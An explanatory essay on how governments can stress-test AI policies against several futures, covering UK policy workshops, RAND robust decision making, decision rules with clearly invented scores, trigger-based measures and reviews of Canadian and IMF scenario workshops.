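In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the UK's Government Office for Science describes how to run the test as a workshop. The people responsible for the policy take part, preferably with some outsiders. After a short introduction to the scenarios, they go through the policy options and make sure that everyone understands the policy's aim, which they need to know to judge whether it has failed. They then split into one group per scenario and spend an hour imagining that the world is as their handout describes. Each group decides whether each policy option is robust, redundant or in need of modification, and gives its reasons. Groups may not change the scenario to make a policy work better.

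The participants then enter the verdicts in a table, with the options down the side and the scenarios across the top. An option that works in every scenario can go ahead, and one that works in none needs revising. If an option works in only some scenarios, the participants can modify it or keep it as a contingency plan. The office's worksheet, *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), allows two hours and 25 minutes for the whole exercise, including a break.

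For its AI scenarios for 2030, the UK government says officials should also ask who would gain or lose from the policy in each scenario, and what they would have to start, stop or change today. The scenarios are deliberately broad, so it encourages departments to write more specific versions for their own fields.

Suppose a government wants outside experts to check dangerous AI systems before anyone relies on them. It proposes that a public institute test every leading model before public release, then amends the rule twice.

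| Version of the rule | Limited path | Expensive path | Explosive path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before public release | Robust | Modify: the best systems go to a few large customers under private contracts | Will not work: companies keep their best systems for their own research |
| Test before any use, including inside the company | Modify: the rule burdens small firms whose models pose little danger | Robust | Modify: a three-month test takes longer than building the next model |
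| Test only above a set level of ability, with testers on site during training | Robust | Robust | Modify: the institute needs enough trained testers before the explosion starts |

The first amendment helps on the explosive path but causes a new problem on the limited one. A ministry that retested the rule only where it had failed would miss this, so each new version has to be tested against every scenario again. Rewording the rule cannot remove the last weakness in the table, because training testers takes time.

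The office's blank template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), uses "will not work" where the main guide uses "redundant". A ministry should record these results separately, because a redundant rule wastes some money, while a rule that does not work leaves people unprotected.

The Government Office for Science calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and says that a complex policy may need several rounds. With 16 people and five scenarios, each group has about three members. Each person judges a policy in only one scenario, so one group may call a policy robust when another would have asked for changes. The office also warns about groupthink and defensiveness around favoured policies, and New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists confirmation bias as a limitation. Officials who have spent a year writing a rule are poorly placed to find its faults, so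 it makes sense to form at least one group from its critics.

### A test with thousands of futures

Robust decision making uses a computer to cover far more futures than a workshop can. In the RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) recommend it for "deep uncertainty", when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the possible values of its inputs are, or how to rank the outcomes. Planning for AI in 2040 involves all three problems.

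Analysts start by listing the available policies, the uncertainties outside the government's control, the measures of success and the possible relationships between them. A computer model combines these into many possible futures. The analysts choose a promising policy and have the computer search for futures in which that policy does much worse than the alternatives. They study what those futures have in common, design a policy that does better in them, and search again.

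Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and pollution in the 21st century, using a simple model that divides the world into a rich North and a poor South. They started with 16 fixed policies, each of which sped up the fall in pollution per unit of output by a set amount in each region. Every policy failed badly in many futures by at least one of four measures of human welfare. Weak policies did too little when the economy grew faster than technology could cut its pollution, and strong ones wasted money when the problem would have been largely solved without them.

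One of the weak policies did well in three futures modelled on published scenarios, but it could fail catastrophically if the assumptions behind one of them changed slightly. Testing an AI policy against just three paths could miss the same kind of failure.

The analysts next tried a policy that adjusted its measures every year to meet a pollution target. In its worst future, meeting the target cost so much that the South's economy collapsed. They therefore added a "safety valve", which relaxes the target if the yearly cost rises above 1 percent of a region's output. The new policy did badly in only 51 of 2,278 futures.

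The analysis uses probabilities only at the end. Lempert and colleagues calculated that each of the 51 bad futures would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others before a different policy did better on average. The 51 would then have a combined probability of almost 19 percent, compared with about 2 percent if all the futures were equally likely. Politicians can therefore judge whether failure is that likely without agreeing on dozens of separate probabilities.

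Analysts could do the same for AI by varying the growth of computing power, the gains from better algorithms, the returns to research, the fall in running costs and the speed of adoption. Five values for each would give 3,125 futures. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes robust decision making for AI because plans that rely on disputed forecasts tend to end in gridlock or overconfidence. Building the model would be the hardest part, because Lempert and colleagues could adapt an existing one, but there is no widely accepted model of how AI's abilities affect jobs, security and politics.

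### Choosing when every policy has a weakness

If no policy is best in every scenario, planners need a rule for choosing one. In the invented case below, a ministry can wait, build oversight capacity (testers, inspectors and legal powers) or invest heavily in computing power. Higher scores are better. The expected values assume a 40 percent chance of the limited path, 35 percent of the expensive path and 25 percent of the explosive path.

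| Option (invented scores) | Limited | Expensive | Explosive | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −50 | −7.1 | −50 | 40 |
| Build oversight capacity | 7 | 6 | −10 | 2.4 | −10 | 3 |
| Invest heavily in computing | 2 | 9 | −30 | −3.6 | −30 | 20 |

To get the expected value of an option, the ministry multiplies each score by the probability of its path and adds the results. For waiting, the expected value is 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × (−50) = −7.1. Under the best-worst-case rule, the ministry ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest.

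Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score any option has in the same scenario. Waiting has no regret on the limited path, where it is the best choice. It has a regret of 5 on the expensive path, where the best option, computing, scores 9, and a regret of 40 on the explosive path, where the best option, oversight capacity, scores −10. Under a rule that the statistician L. J. Savage described, the ministry chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

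Building oversight capacity ranks first under all three rules, although it scores highest only on the explosive path. On the other two paths, it scores just 3 points below the best option.

Waiting has a higher expected value than building capacity only if an explosion is very unlikely. If the limited path is three times as likely as the expensive one, and *p* is the probability of the explosive path, waiting is better when

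8.5 × (1 − p) − 50p > 6.75 × (1 − p) − 10p

This holds only while *p* is below about 4 percent, so a sceptic who accepts the scores would have to be more than about 96 percent sure that explosive development won't happen.

The same calculation shows which signposts could change this decision. Suppose AI agents fail to get their research papers accepted by 2031, and the ministry lowers its probability for the explosive path from 25 percent to 12. Building capacity still has an expected value of 4.7, compared with 1.1 for waiting. Waiting becomes the better choice only if a signpost lowers the probability below about 3 percent.

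Other changes do affect the result. The table below shows which option wins under each rule.

| Change to the invented case | Highest expected value | Best worst case | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Capacity | Capacity | Capacity |
| The explosive path has a 2 percent chance, and the limited path is three times as likely as the expensive one | Wait | Capacity | Capacity |
| Capacity scores −40 on the explosive path | Computing | Computing | Computing |
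| Added scenario with a 20 percent chance: AI becomes general and cheap at an ordinary pace | Capacity | Capacity | Computing |

In the third row, inspectors cannot keep up with AI that improves itself, so computing ranks first under every rule. But under the regret rule, capacity ranks first unless its score on the explosive path falls below −38. The ministry therefore needs only a good idea of whether oversight would achieve anything at all, not a precise score.

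The last row adds a scenario outside the three paths. In it, waiting scores 5, capacity 8 and computing 30, because a country with many chips can use cheap general AI everywhere. Capacity's largest regret rises from 3 to 22, just above computing's 20. The best worst case does not change, because that rule does not count missed gains.

### Measures that wait for a trigger

A ministry can use an adaptive policy instead of committing to one fixed policy until 2040. It prepares measures now and puts them into effect when a chosen signpost appears. In an early example, *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) suggests a safety valve for climate policy, so that emissions fall without the cost getting too high. For AI, a parliament could pass a law now that gives inspectors extra powers once algorithms start improving faster on the same chips.

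AI companies' safety policies already use triggers that tie safeguards to what a model can do. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, these triggers work well for deciding whether one company should deploy a model, but poorly for responding to events outside that company. The paper predicts that organisations will either freeze or improvise in a crisis unless they agree on external signposts and commit to their responses in advance.

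Waiting for a trigger saves money if the explosion never comes. Suppose preparing a triggered response scores 9 on the limited path and 5 on the expensive one. On the explosive path, it scores −15 if the trigger comes in time and −50 if it comes too late. With a 10 percent chance of an explosion, and the limited path again three times as likely as the expensive one, the triggered response has an expected value of 5.7 if the trigger always comes in time, compared with 5.1 for building capacity at once. Building at once is better if the trigger comes too late in more than about 18 percent of explosive cases. If an explosion has a 25 percent chance, building at once is better even if the trigger always comes in time.

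On a fast path, the trigger could easily come too late. In the simplest model of AI that improves its own software, with returns to research of 1.2 and a first doubling that takes four months, the process lasts 37 months. Suppose the trigger is the third doubling, in month 11, and the government receives the figures three months later. If the law and the inspectors are ready and the government needs only a month to act, oversight starts in month 15, when software is about 24 times as efficient as at the start. If it first needs 18 months to pass a law and hire inspectors, oversight starts in month 32, when software is more than 200,000 times as efficient. Even if software reached its limit well before that, the slower government would have used most of the available time.

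Even noticing the acceleration would be difficult, because in this model the third doubling takes only about 12 days less than the second, a difference nobody could see in quarterly figures. A government that waits until it is sure will therefore act later still, while one that acts on weaker evidence will have more false alarms. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 point and a missed explosion as a loss of 40, acting is worthwhile once the chance of an explosion is above 1/41, or about 2.4 percent. Weak evidence can therefore be enough to justify a cheap measure that is easy to reverse, such as sending in more inspectors. Closing data centres would cost much more and should require stronger evidence.

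Some preparations take too long to leave until the trigger. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) points out that to use AI, public bodies have to change their routines, data practices and culture as well as buy it. No emergency law can make those changes in a month. Sarma and colleagues warn that on the shortest credible timelines, many preparations may not be ready in time. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the capacity and resources to act early and expand their response as needed. In practice, this means hiring and training inspectors first and giving them wider powers later.

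Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers may also feign adaptability to delay hard choices, hoping that the problem will go away or become somebody else's. A serious adaptive policy names the signpost, the measure and the person who has to act, and sets aside the money in advance.

### Guessed scores, extreme scenarios and missing ones

The scores in such a table are guesses, so the result only looks precise, but the ministry can check how large the errors would have to be to change the decision. In the original invented case, capacity would still have the smallest maximum regret even if all nine scores were off by 4 points in the least favourable direction. The 4 percent threshold for waiting is much more sensitive to errors. It would fall to 0.6 percent if waiting scored 8 instead of 10 on the limited path.

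Such checks don't help with the more basic problem of measuring lost wages, security and human lives on a single scale. Lempert and colleagues partly avoid it by judging each policy separately on their four measures, which give different weight to the environment and to people outside rich countries. Readers can then see whose values a policy fails to satisfy.

Extreme scenarios can also dominate the result. Suppose an opponent of oversight adds a scenario in which an inspector leaks a dangerous model, so that capacity scores −100 and the other options score 0. Capacity's largest regret is now 100, and computing wins. Anyone who can add scenarios can therefore change which option wins. Lempert and colleagues note that Savage described several faults of his rule. It can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, participants can manipulate it by lying about how likely they think each future is,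 and one person's opinion counts as much as an opinion shared by a hundred.

Expected value has a similar weakness. If waiting scored −5,000 on the explosive path instead of −50, its expected value would be lower than capacity's whenever the chance of that path exceeded about 0.04 percent. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably.

The best reply is to ask how likely the extreme scenario would have to be to change the decision, as the RAND analysts did with their 51 bad futures. If the three paths keep their relative probabilities, the leak would need a probability of about 6 percent before another policy had a higher expected value than building capacity. A ministry that thinks the leak is much less likely than that can keep the scenario in its set and still build capacity.

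A policy that is robust across the chosen scenarios may also fail in one that nobody thought of. Lempert and colleagues asked experts to invent surprises that might defeat the safety valve. The experts suggested a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in virtual worlds and care about nothing that matters to people today. None of these seriously weakened the case for the policy. With breakthroughs included, it did badly in 61 of 2,264 futures, and a different policy became better once each of those was only five times as likely as the others. Lempert and colleagues concede that with more time the experts would have found surprises that cast doubt on the policy.

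They advise analysts to include doubtful futures, because leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one. This advice worsens the problem of extreme scenarios, so analysts should follow it only if they also work out how likely each damaging future would have to be.

Testing a policy against many futures gives less protection if they all come from the same model. If a model's builders assume that more chips always bring more ability, all 3,125 of its futures share that assumption. A ministry would probably learn more from two models, one built by people who expect AI to stall and one by people who expect explosive development, than from ten times as many runs of either.

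## What policy tests have recommended and whether they improve decisions

Officials and researchers have held workshops on what governments should do about AI in several possible futures. About 30 people attended one in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

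### Two workshops

In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers to get 30 possible futures for 2030. They chose five for the workshop. In the first, AI stalls, and in the second, it comes close to AGI. The other three have superintelligence controlled by several actors, one actor or nobody. They think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence on such a short timeline, but included controlled superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

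None of the five workshop scenarios stops at AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat AGI as a brief stage, because its owner could run many fast copies and superintelligence would soon follow. The workshop had no scenario in which a few organisations have AGI for years before anyone has superintelligence, which might happen on the expensive path, where running many copies would cost too much.

The discussions varied in quality. Participants who considered a stall, in which AI stops improving, concluded that the spread of existing AI would still transform national security. In the scenario where only China had superintelligence, participants found no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. When asked what Canada should do if its alliance with the United States weakened, some suggested hoping to be on the Americans' good side, which can't be tested as a policy.

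The International Monetary Fund held a similar exercise in December 2025, which Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) describe in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts worked in six groups. Both scenarios assume that AI can do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s, but AI spreads slowly and unevenly in one and fast in the other. Each group first worked out what would happen over five years if policies stayed the same, then discussed what governments could do about it.

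The participants expected that if AI spreads fast, income tax revenue would fall just as more people need support, especially in countries that buy their AI services from abroad. They wanted benefits that do not depend on having had a job, and better taxes on capital income and "economic rents" (the profits a company makes because it lacks competition) instead of a simple tax on robots. Financial supervisors would need to know how much banks have lent to businesses that depend on AI.

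The IMF exercise did not test any of this against a future in which AI stalls. The slow scenario is a rough substitute for studying the effects on jobs, but a worse one for studying loans, because a data centre operator may still repay its debts if customers arrive five years late but will not if they never arrive.

### Recommendations from studies without a workshop

The Centre for Future Generations draws five takeaways from its scenarios, including that automated research could outpace human oversight and that power could concentrate among those who control chips, data centres and leading models. It recommends more resilience in cybersecurity, the economy, the information people rely on, and public institutions. These takeaways are sensible starting points for a policy test, but they are too general to be tested themselves.

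A government that knew it was on the limited path still wouldn't know whether to allow open publication of AI models. AI remains short of general ability in both endings of the Centre's plateau scenario. In one, models that anyone can download keep prices low. In the ending with the automated attacks, the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but too late to recall the copies already in use.

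In their RAND Europe study, Negele and colleagues warn that Europe could lose a great deal either by investing too early or by failing to secure access to critical AI capabilities. They did not compare policies across several futures, but recommend an AGI preparedness report that would. They want it modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, with a lead author of the highest political standing and a small team free to reach its own conclusions. The report would be ready within about six months, for presentation to the European Council.

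One of the report's hardest questions would be how much computing power to build and how much to rent abroad. Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has roughly 75 percent. If the world total tripled in a year, Europe would have to increase its capacity sixfold to reach 10 percent. Building that much would be a very expensive mistake if AI development followed the limited path.

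Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, published four scenarios in *Foresight on AI* in February 2026. The report is based on a literature review and conversations with officials and AI experts. It presents much of its material through comics and invented documents, such as a letter from 2035 in which an insurer refunds a customer $8,634.74 because a faulty AI system had inflated his premiums. The office says it offers no specific policy guidance, so the report has no recommendations to compare with the others.

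The four scenarios cover AI that is everywhere, AI companions, unreliable AI in institutions, and disruption at work. All four could happen in the same country at once, so testing a policy against each one separately could miss the combinations. The scenarios are more useful for finding cases that officials have overlooked. In one example, a grants office becomes less productive because it receives thousands of misleading applications written by AI. This could happen without AGI, so it belongs in any test of the limited path.

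In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), the economist Anton Korinek asked governments to stress-test their economic and financial policies against three of the scenarios from his model with Suh: business as usual, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within five years. He gave each a probability above 10 percent. He also suggested small basic incomes that governments could raise when necessary. The five-year scenario runs until late 2028, so it could still come true.

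Korinek later wrote parts of an expert report for the G7 countries. According to UVA Today's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?* (2025), the report contains ten recommendations for immediate action, such as quickly building AI expertise inside institutions, and a matrix that governments can use to check how ready they are for each scenario. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists eight challenges for policymakers. In slides from 2026, Korinek argues that governments should respond to labour market disruption through taxes and spending, because interest rates are too blunt a tool.

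In a country with 50 million adults, even a small basic income of €50 a month would cost €30 billion a year. A single yearly payment of €50 would cost €2.5 billion and would still test whether the government could reach everyone. If AI development follows the limited path, the country would get little more than a working payment system for its money, so the cheaper version makes more sense until jobs start to disappear.

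### Which measures depend on the path

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort their recommendations into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most or all of their scenarios, and "necessary bets", which are mainly needed to prevent the worst outcome in a particular scenario. Their scenarios do not exactly match the limited, expensive and explosive paths, so the table below separates their judgements from inferences about the three paths.

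| Measure | Where it helps | If another path comes | Whose sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident monitoring and emergency plans | Every path | Still useful | Cass-Beggs and da Mota, "no regrets" |
| Better defences against cyberattacks and new diseases | Every path | Still useful | Cass-Beggs and da Mota, "no regrets" |
| Tracking AI's abilities, adoption and effects on jobs | Every path | Still useful | Inference from Korinek's advice |
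| Technical experts in government | Every path | Still useful | Inference from the G7 report |
| Income support for mass displacement | Mainly the explosive path | High cost for a problem that few people have | Inference; Cass-Beggs and da Mota call it a bet on AI just short of AGI |
| Very large public investment in computing | Mainly the expensive path | Empty data centres if AI stalls; a faster race if it takes off | Inference |
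| Long retraining courses for particular office jobs | Mainly the limited path | Workers spend years preparing for jobs that disappear | Inference |
| Fewer rules, to speed up adoption | Limited path | Harmful on the explosive path, where it removes checks when they matter most | Cass-Beggs and da Mota call it a bet on a stall; the harm is an inference |
| International limits on how much work AI takes over | Explosive path | Harmful on the limited path, where countries give up useful tools | Inference; Cass-Beggs and da Mota call it a bet on AI just short of AGI |

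Calling these measures "no regrets" is a slight exaggeration, because they all cost money that a government could spend on something else. For example, an incident office with 50 staff would waste a small amount of money if it had no incidents to investigate.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota also count investment in widespread access to computing power as a "no regrets" measure. This seems to contradict the table, but the difference is mostly in scale. Renting some capacity for universities and small companies would be useful on any path, while building several gigawatts of data centres pays off only if demand keeps growing.

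Their view of income support is a better reason to doubt the table. They expect massive job losses in the most exposed occupations while AI is still short of AGI, which could happen on the limited path too. If they are right, a government that waits for signs of explosive development before preparing new forms of support will be too late. The IMF participants had a similar worry, that retraining is less reliable when the jobs people train for are also disappearing.

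Planners would normally carry out the "no regrets" measures first and only prepare the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may have to implement both as soon as possible, because AI could improve suddenly and the costs are modest compared with the risks, but they don't estimate those costs. Some of the bets also conflict, since a government can't remove obstacles to adoption and limit adoption in the same kind of work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose the broadest limits only "if needed", so in practice governments would only prepare that bet until then. Their argument is stronger for measures that don't conflict, such as emergency shutdown procedures and isolated backup networks.

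### Whether any decision changed

None of the Ottawa report, the IMF note or Policy Horizons Canada names a law, budget or programme that changed because of the exercise. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because both workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The report would therefore not mention an official who later rewrote a plan. The UK's scenarios from June 2026 have had little time to influence a budget.

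The method has spread. Korinek recommended scenario planning in a 2023 article, helped bring it into the G7 report, and co-organised the IMF workshop. Barhoumi and colleagues now suggest that fiscal analysis could include scenarios in which workers' share of income falls permanently. If such scenarios appear in the IMF's advice to individual countries, outsiders will be able to trace an effect of the exercise.

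The same people appear in several of these projects. Cass-Beggs spoke at the IMF workshop, and staff from Policy Horizons Canada led two of the discussion groups in Ottawa. The reports' agreement that governments need more monitoring and expertise is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

Slow publication also makes the advice less useful. Participants in the Ottawa workshop asked for faster policymaking, but the report came out in 2026, at least ten months after the workshop. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 2.7-fold in ten months.

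### What experiments show about scenario exercises

Researchers have tested scenario exercises on other subjects, with mixed results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes the best-known problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to imagine detailed futures for countries such as Canada. As they did so, they judged those futures more likely, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. Open-minded experts were more prone to this than those with one firm theory, probably because they found it easier to believe many stories.

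Suppose a ministry gives the limited, expensive and explosive paths probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. After a day-long workshop of vivid stories about the paths, its officials find each one believable and give each 50 percent. These probabilities add up to 150 percent, and scaling them back to 100 leaves each path with a third. The explosive path has gained about eight points, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. It is therefore safer to write down probabilities before the workshop and change them only when there is new evidence.

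In an experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning improved decisions and made the students less susceptible to framing, which means choosing differently when the same facts are worded another way. A minister, for example, may react differently to "10 percent of jobs will go" and "90 percent of jobs will stay". The effect on ministers could be much smaller because, unlike students working on a business case, they have voters and a budget to worry about.

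Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied professionals judging long-term investments. Using scenarios did not make the professionals generally more or less confident. Their opinion of an investment rose if it did well in the scenario they had used and fell if it did badly. After working with several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible options.

This makes the choice of scenarios very important. The organisers in Ottawa deliberately preferred extreme futures, and participants who spend a day on them will probably come away favouring strong measures. The problem is worse when each person works on only one scenario, as in the IMF's groups. Organisers could have the groups swap scenarios halfway through and include at least one future in which the proposed policy is unnecessary.

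None of these experiments tested AI policy or followed a government to see whether its decisions turned out better. A proper test would need many more people than the Ottawa workshop, which had about 30 and no comparison group. Suppose 30 percent of officials change their preferred policy after an ordinary briefing and 50 percent do so after a scenario exercise. Researchers would need about 93 officials in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Even a study of that size would not show whether the officials' new preferences were better.

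### Preparation and accuracy

Defenders of scenario exercises can reply that Tetlock's finding is irrelevant because scenarios are meant to prepare people, not to improve their forecasts. Cass-Beggs and da Mota take this view when they invite readers to ask "What if they occurred?" about futures that seem unlikely. One participant compared planning for uncontrollable AI to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. For example, backup systems that work without the internet would help in an ordinary cyberattack even if superintelligence never arrives.

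The reply is convincing for cheap measures. An emergency plan that costs €1 million and would prevent €200 million of damage in an explosion is worth having if the chance of an explosion is above 0.5 percent. If a vivid scenario wrongly raises an official's estimate from 2 percent to 6 percent, the decision stays the same. But a programme that costs €20 billion and would prevent €400 billion of damage is worthwhile only if the chance is above 5 percent, so the same error would make a bad investment look like a good one. Accurate estimates therefore matter most for expensive programmes, where Tetlock's problem could do the most harm.

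People can also imagine a disaster without preparing for it. Participants in Ottawa cited COVID-19 as a threat that experts had anticipated but governments had not adequately prepared for. If the benefit of workshops is better preparation, researchers could measure it directly. A year after a workshop, they could run an unannounced drill in which an AI system shuts down a payment network, and compare how quickly agencies that had attended and agencies that had not respond. If those that had attended were no faster, the workshop would have failed to provide that benefit.
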